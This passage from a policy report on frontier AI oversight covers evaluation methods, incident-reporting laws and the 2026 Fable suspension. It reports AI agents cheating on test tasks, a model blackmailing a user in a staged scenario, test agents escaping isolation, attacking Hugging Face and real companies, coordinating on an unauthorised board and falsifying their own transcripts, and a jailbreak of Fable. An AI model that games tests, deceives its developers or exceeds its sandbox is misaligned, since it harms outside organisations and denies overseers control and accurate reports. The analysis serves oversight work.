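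| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The regulator restricts it |
| Marked it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | The regulator restricts it |

The regulator would also have to decide how to handle uncertainty. Thirty hours falls within both intervals in the table, so neither of the first two estimates is strong evidence that Sol is over or under a 30-hour limit. On either estimate, the regulator could not justify restricting Sol if the law required strong evidence that a model was over the limit, or releasing it if the law required strong evidence that it was under. Sol would have exceeded a limit of 10 hours on all three estimates, but a limit of 100 hours only on the highest.

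None of the three methods is clearly right. Marking cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, and it could let a model stay under a legal limit partly because it cheated. Marking it as success credits Sol with programming ability that it did not show. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice also depends on the purpose of the test, since a regulator worried about hacking might count the extraction of hidden code as evidence of hacking ability.

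The choice would have mattered less for earlier models. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so even the upper end was far below 30 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had provided a version with fewer restrictions and let METR read the model's reasoning, but this still counts as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns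 the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also observed Sol reasoning about the test environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

### Reading too much into a positive result

Testers can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. In May 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept rewriting the scenario to remove the model's other options.

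Two months later, UK AISI criticised much of the research on whether models scheme against their users. It found that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the criticism as evidence that the tests were designed "to grab headlines". Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, said he wanted to show people what the risks look like.

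The study shows that a model could blackmail someone in that situation, but it doesn't indicate how often this would happen in normal use, which officials would need to know before restricting a product. A control condition, such as the same emails without the threat of shutdown, would at least help identify what caused the behaviour.

### When tests reach real people

A year after that criticism, UK AISI saw deception in a test not designed to produce it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

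In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but said harm was sometimes narrowly avoided.

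Staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents did not break out of their test environment. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters, and nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. The actions began on 25 July. Staff noticed them on 28 July, when security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. UK AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

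Developers have made worse mistakes. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

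In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

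Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case in which OpenAI's models, also in a test run by Irregular, broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

The six runs were a small share of the 141,006, about one in 23,500, but each reached an organisation that had not agreed to take part. Laws that require testing would lead more organisations to run such exercises, some with less experience than UK AISI. Testers could cut off internet access entirely, but a model's failure would be less informative because real attackers have that access. UK AISI is instead building controls that limit where agents can connect and monitoring that can block them during a run. A law that requires testing could set similar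 minimum standards and specify who pays if a test damages someone's systems.

### Developers' claims and outside findings

Officials can check some developers' claims against outside tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. It gave V4 Pro an overall score of 800 and Opus 4.6 a score of 999, which means Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

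CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek when it repeated one of the company's tests, and it did not find that DeepSeek had invented its figures. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's estimate also depends on choices, such as weighting hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, and different weights could change the gap. Its finding is more credible mainly because it committed to its tests in advance.

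DeepSeek has a commercial reason to make its model look strong, but a developer describing a danger that might lead to restrictions has a reason to understate it. METR examined one such case in autumn 2026, when Anthropic let it interview employees and study about 11 weeks of internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

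METR also compared this with Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference could come partly from timing, since METR's data ran until late October. Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. A government that tests only released models could miss the acceleration for the same reason.

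Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed some of the details. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up. CAISI has not published a comparable check of an American developer's claims about an unreleased model.

### What the four positions can take from this

Voluntary cooperation has produced some of the deepest access so far. Besides Anthropic's internal data, METR received the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report published in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the companies decided when to give access and what the public could read afterwards. Officials who rely on agreements cannot count on getting the same access to the model that worries them most.

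Test results are a fairly good basis for a duty to report dangerous findings, because a success in a properly run test is hard to dispute. A report that testers found nothing should not count as clearance. Reports would also need to state how much computing time the model had, which safeguards were on, what access the testers had and how they treated cheating. Otherwise, as in the METR example, two developers with the same results could truthfully report 11.3 hours and 71 hours.

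When testing is compulsory, officials have good grounds to block a model that has repeatedly completed a realistic attack, but much weaker grounds to declare a model safe because it failed to complete one. Lawmakers could help testers miss fewer abilities by guaranteeing them access and time. The 30-day review in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill includes about 21 business days, just enough to meet the European figure if testers get the model on the first day. Release by default after the review would mean only that the NSA had run out of time, so officials should avoid presenting it as approval.

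People who want to stop development first can fairly argue that a dangerous ability may exist for months before anyone finds it. But weak tests are not evidence that the next model will be dangerous, and a compute limit avoids the need to measure abilities only by covering harmless models too. Barnett's plan also relies partly on tests, since he judges that people can keep using existing models, and he could be wrong if evaluators have missed something.

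## What existing reporting duties have produced

Officials can use a developer's test results only if the developer shares them. Companies sometimes do so voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the encryption weaknesses. Lawmakers therefore need to know whether a legal duty would produce reports that officials would not otherwise get. There is little evidence on this, because the first American reporting duty lasted about a year and its results are secret. The laws passed since are new, and much of what outsiders know comes from three incidents in 2026 that involved OpenAI.

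### The first American duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, large general-purpose models that could threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests. These included tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

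The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order set the threshold for a cluster at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running perfectly, could train a model at the 10^26 threshold in:

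10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Officials would therefore know who owned the machines for such a run, even if a company kept quiet about its plans.

Commerce sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline for doing so. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on covered training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

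The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CIO Dive reports that he called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome.

The law kept the survey answers confidential, so nobody outside government can say whether any company reported a dangerous capability. Commerce does not appear to have published even the number of companies that replied. In September 2024 the department said that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so few finished models could have crossed it before Trump cancelled the order four months later. Officials therefore probably learned more from the survey about companies' plans and security than about what their models could do.

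Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued that makers of weapons, intelligence equipment and security software would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether enemies could misuse them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, replied that parts of the order went beyond the Act, which earlier presidents had used for tangible shortages and production crises. Trump cancelled the order before any court settled the question. If a future president revived the duty by executive order, companies could challenge it on the same grounds.

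### The duties now in law

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require reporting, although New York's requirement does not take effect until January 2027. The table relies on the text of California's SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the EU's AI Act and code of practice.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
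|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
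| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | A "serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. The state can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The European maximum for a company of that size is at least 15 times as large.

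These laws mainly require incident reports, but officials get some information about capabilities by other routes. Every three months, large developers must send California a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the developer chooses which assessments to make, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing risk less thoroughly. Companies that sign the EU's code also send the AI Office a report on each new model, including test results. This is the closest thing to a capability report in any of these systems, but signing the code is voluntary.

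California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. LawAI notes that the office cannot use them to warn another developer whose models might fail in the same way. European officials must also keep reports confidential, though the AI Act allows them to share some information with foreign regulators.

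Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315. According to CSIS, the law requires outside evaluation of models, which California and New York leave optional. An outside evaluator might notice an incident that the developer had missed or chosen not to report.

Congress could let developers file one national report instead of several without overriding the states. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule, and New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

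China has separate duties for AI services and for cybersecurity. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to assess and register publicly available services that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. These filings largely concern the content a service might produce for the public, and the measures exempt models that a company uses only internally. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of computer networks must also report significant cybersecurity incidents, within one hour in some cases and within four in most others. If a Chinese model broke into another company's network, the victim would have to report serious damage, but it is less clear whether the model's developer would have to report the incident.

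### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran large numbers of agents. Some were built on an internal model that it did not intend to release, and others on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July while the episode was under way. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

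Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. OpenAI told the public the next day. It also reported the breach to the EU AI Office.

An independent investigation published by METR on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. LawAI adds that some agents also falsified the transcripts of their own activity.

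The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer learns of an incident, so even New York's 72-hour limit would not have required OpenAI to report in the week after the attack, before it made the connection. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest break-in by its own models. LawAI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

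A first report may also contain little about what went wrong. California requires only the date of an incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information, lists the same four items for New York. A developer in California may amend its report later but does not have to. An official who had only the first report might have learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, but not that hundreds of them had worked together.

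Under the EU's code, by contrast, developers must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Repeated reports are especially useful when agents have falsified their transcripts, because a developer relying on its own records could unknowingly give officials a false account.

### Whether the law would have required a report

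The breach began during an evaluation, and several laws and bills treat tests differently from ordinary use. The table applies each law and bill to the Hugging Face case, counting time from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. It treats New York's law and the proposals as if they had been in force and covered companies of OpenAI's size.

| Law or proposal | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Latest date for a first report |
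|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Doubtful | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Doubtful | 23 July |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | Probably | 25 July under the code |
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Very probably | 27 July |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | 4 August |
| Commerce's proposed rule of 2024 | Probably, if Commerce asked about it | After the quarterly notice due on 15 October |

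SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. A catastrophe counts only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The breach met none of these conditions.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that falsified their transcripts did deceive OpenAI, and the exception for evaluations might not apply because a hacking test is not designed to elicit that kind of deception. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and LawAI argues that no developer can judge this with confidence. It is also unclear from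 public data whether the internal model was trained with enough computing power for the law to cover it.

California's governor has since ordered state officials to recommend changes, including a definition that covers breaches like this one. LawAI would require developers to report four kinds of event even if they cause no harm: unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, and damage to critical infrastructure. A developer can establish that one of these has happened without estimating the chance of a future catastrophe. LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's models, since more efficient training will make the 10^26 threshold obsolete.

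New York's law defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A shorter deadline would help officials only if the breach counted as an incident.

The EU's difficulty arose because legislators first defined "serious incident" for AI systems with a particular use, and kept that definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only harm to property could fit the Hugging Face case, but "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects.

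The European Commission's guidelines deal with this by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's weights, including by the model itself. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds the Commission's interpretation convincing because the duty exists to tell officials about this sort of risk.

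The AI Act also generally applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI's internal model was not for sale. OpenAI had a clearer reason to report because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. LawAI argues that, because a model's involvement can be indirect, a report about Sol also had to describe the internal model that did most of the damage. LawAI doesn't think the test setting removed the duty, because the Act requires developers to test their models in this way. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could more easily have argued that it had nothing to report.

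Moran's bill would have been harder to avoid. The US House of Representatives text excludes behaviour in tests only if the test was designed to provoke it and the model was not in normal use. Sol was in public use when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and although OpenAI could say that it had asked them to hack, it had not asked them to attack that company. The bill also has a separate category, with no exclusion for tests, for capabilities that could materially help attacks on widely used digital infrastructure. The bill would have applied only if Commerce had first designated the models as covered.

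Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran two days after OpenAI's announcement. It covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A lawyer could argue that the incident qualifies because the test ended when the agents reached a real company. But the bill applies only to systems that operators offer to others and that earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. The internal model was never on sale, and Sol had been on sale for only a few days, so the incident that prompted the bill would fall outside it unless regulators counted revenue from OpenAI's earlier products.

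### RubyGems and Medicare

Another test of the European reporting duty came in May 2026, when OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office.

In June a breach involving OpenAI affected a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. OpenAI has not said whether it also told the AI Office.

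LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain these gaps. OpenAI might have decided that the RubyGems packages were not a "serious" breach, or that the AI Act did not cover the models involved. Clearer guidelines would make either position harder to defend. LawAI would like the guidelines to explicitly include attacks by a model, and to cover near misses that show a materially greater risk.

OpenAI, which was subject to a reporting duty, reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but this is weak evidence that such a duty brings out hidden information. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI soon disclosed its own part to the public, so the report revealed little that was not already public or about to be. The AI Office received no report in the RubyGems case, which is a better test because OpenAI's part in it became known only later.

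However, all three incidents involved one company and happened before August 2026, when the duty was new and ambiguous and officials could not yet enforce it with fines. They therefore do not show that mandatory reporting fails.

### What a count of reports would show

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published the number of reports it has received. From 1 January 2027, California must produce an annual summary of the incidents its officials have reviewed, with the data anonymized and combined.

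The total will be hard to interpret because it depends on three quantities:

number of reports = number of incidents × share that developers notice × share of those that they report

The number of incident reports can rise without AI models becoming more dangerous. Suppose there are 100 incidents in a year, and developers notice 40 of them and report half of those, so the state receives 20 reports. If stricter enforcement made developers report 90 per cent of the incidents they noticed, the state would receive 36. If better monitoring let them notice 80 incidents and they still reported half, it would receive 40. A year with few reports could also mean that developers had stopped looking for incidents.

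California could make its summary more useful by stating how long each incident went unnoticed and whether the developer, a victim or someone else found it first. The Hugging Face incident went unnoticed for about a week, and the victim found it first. If most incidents followed that pattern, officials would learn that developers' monitoring was weak, even without knowing how many incidents went undetected.

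### Results in aviation and computer security

Danish air traffic controllers once risked punishment for admitting a mistake, and they filed about 15 reports a year. A law passed in 2001 made reporting compulsory but kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The number of mistakes can hardly have risen sixtyfold, so controllers must have left most of them unreported before the law.

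The Danish law introduced the duty and the protection together, so it is unclear which contributed more to the increase. American pilots report voluntarily to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, which suggests that protection can lead to many reports even when reporting is voluntary.

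LawAI suggests a similar approach for AI, in which the European Commission could promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to monitor them more closely instead of fining them. This would give companies a reason to report doubtful cases. But a developer could also escape punishment for carelessness by reporting the resulting incident.

A duty backed by fines can also increase reporting. From May 2018, European data protection law required organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 reports in roughly the first year, up from 3,300 in an earlier year, according to its *GDPR: One Year On* (2019). Fewer than one in five of the cases it closed required the organisation to take further action, and fewer than one in 200 led to a fine or a formal improvement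 plan. Officials therefore spent much of their time on minor reports. The same could happen in California if every case of a model getting around its controls became reportable.

Reporting duties may reduce harm only slightly. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares American states as they adopted, at different times, laws that make companies tell customers when someone has stolen their data. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. A warning lets customers cancel a card or watch their accounts, but many do nothing, and some of the stolen data is already in use by then.

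These comparisons fail in several ways. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others, but most AI reports would probably come from a handful of developers, so removing their names would hide little. A small number of reports also makes patterns harder to find. Those patterns go out of date sooner because developers replace their models within months, while airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades.

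A developer whose model attacked someone else also has more to lose by reporting it than a company whose customer database was stolen, which is usually a victim of the crime even if its security was poor. The developer resembles the Danish controllers in this respect, which strengthens the case for legal protection. But the developer is also a large company with lawyers, investors and competitors, and a promise not to punish it would not remove the commercial cost of bad publicity.

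After a serious aviation accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the aviation regulator, examines the wreckage and records itself rather than relying on reports alone. No American agency has an equivalent role for AI, and METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the Hugging Face breach. LawAI recommends that California's Office of Emergency Services have the power to compel testimony and records, examine a developer's systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

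The results from aviation and data protection also concern events that have already happened, such as an error in flight or a stolen database. They are reasonable evidence that a well-designed duty would bring in more AI incident reports, but much weaker evidence for predictions about capability reports, which require a developer to recognise a danger before anything has gone wrong.

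## Whether a government can act on a warning in time

A report about a dangerous capability helps only if officials can act on it before attackers get the same capability. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline about a day after a warning. Restoring them took nearly three weeks, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a fix.

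### Responses from mildest to strongest

Officials have seven main options. The times below are rough estimates, based where possible on the cases of 2026.

| Response | Legal power it needs | Staff it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | None for a general warning | Analysts who know which organisations are exposed | Hours to days |
| Fix vulnerable systems | Existing powers over federal agencies; private owners mostly decide for themselves | Engineers at software makers and operators | Days for a software patch, years for new encryption |
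| Limit access to selected users | None if the developer agrees; otherwise export controls or a new law | People to vet each user | Days to weeks |
| Require better safeguards | Developer's consent, or a power to withhold approval | Testers who can attack the new safeguards | About two weeks in June 2026 |
| Delay release | Developer's consent, or a law on review before release | Model evaluators | 30 to 60 days in current schemes and bills |
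| Suspend a released model | An emergency power | Testers and lawyers, including some to decide when to lift the order | About a day in June 2026 |
| Order a complete shutdown, including the developer's own use | A new law | Inspectors who can confirm that the model has stopped | Hours, if the developer has prepared for it |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the first two options can do much, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

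Stronger responses cost more, so they need better evidence. Acting is worthwhile when:

p > c ÷ (r × L)

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, c is the cost of the response, L is the harm if nobody acts, and r is the share of that harm the response would prevent. Suppose the harm would be $10 billion. A warning that costs $1 million and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile if p is above 0.1 per cent. A suspension that costs $500 million and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile if p is above 10 per cent. But if attackers could get nearly the same help from another model, the suspension might prevent only 5 per cent of the harm, and it would do no better than break even if the danger were certain. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June was largely about how large r was.

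### Giving defenders Mythos first

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine several into a working attack without help. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the flaws. It then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

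Foreign governments and businesses also wanted to use the model to check their code. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The episode still damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA began pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

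Every new partner can protect more systems but may also let an attacker in. The partner lists came to about 210 organisations if they did not overlap. If each organisation had an independent 1 in 100 chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent with the first 12 partners and about 88 per cent with 210. A government that relies on staged release therefore needs to agree with the developer on who may join and who can remove partners.

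Only defenders had access to the model for about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards good enough for one. By then, competition had also reduced the defenders' head start. In May, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack as often as the April version of Mythos Preview.

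### The June suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for selected Glasswing partners, had fewer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

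Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

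The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An administration official said that the government spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

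The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer by about 10 p.m. The letter did not forbid American staff from using the models internally.

### The evidence

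Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated this with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could write the same code. The eight included Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, suspending Fable took little away from attackers.

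Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Other security experts told the administration in an open letter that rival models had the same weakness.

Officials were more worried about what the jailbreak might lead to. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office. He told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI does such assessments.

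The government has not published that evaluation, and it had only about a day between Jassy's warning and the letter. Testers could repeat a simple jailbreak in that time, but they would have struggled to establish whether it gave users anything they could not already get from other models. Commerce also made the decision without an interagency review, which Kessler said the law did not require.

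### The legal authority

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Applying this kind of order to an AI service was new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but it would still have to show that using a model counts as exporting it.

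Export rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a user can train a rival model on many of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

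Legal experts disagreed about how strong the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling.

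### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the talks there had stalled by 16 June. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

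On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for current and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also said publicly that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing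 power for testing.

Neither side opposes a government power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic objected that the order did not follow a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know his office has tools to limit a model if they do not follow the June executive order. The scheme is voluntary on paper, but these tools create an effective penalty for refusing, and officials have published no standard for when they would use it.

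### How much changes while officials decide

In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The growth over a period of t months is therefore:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 4.7)

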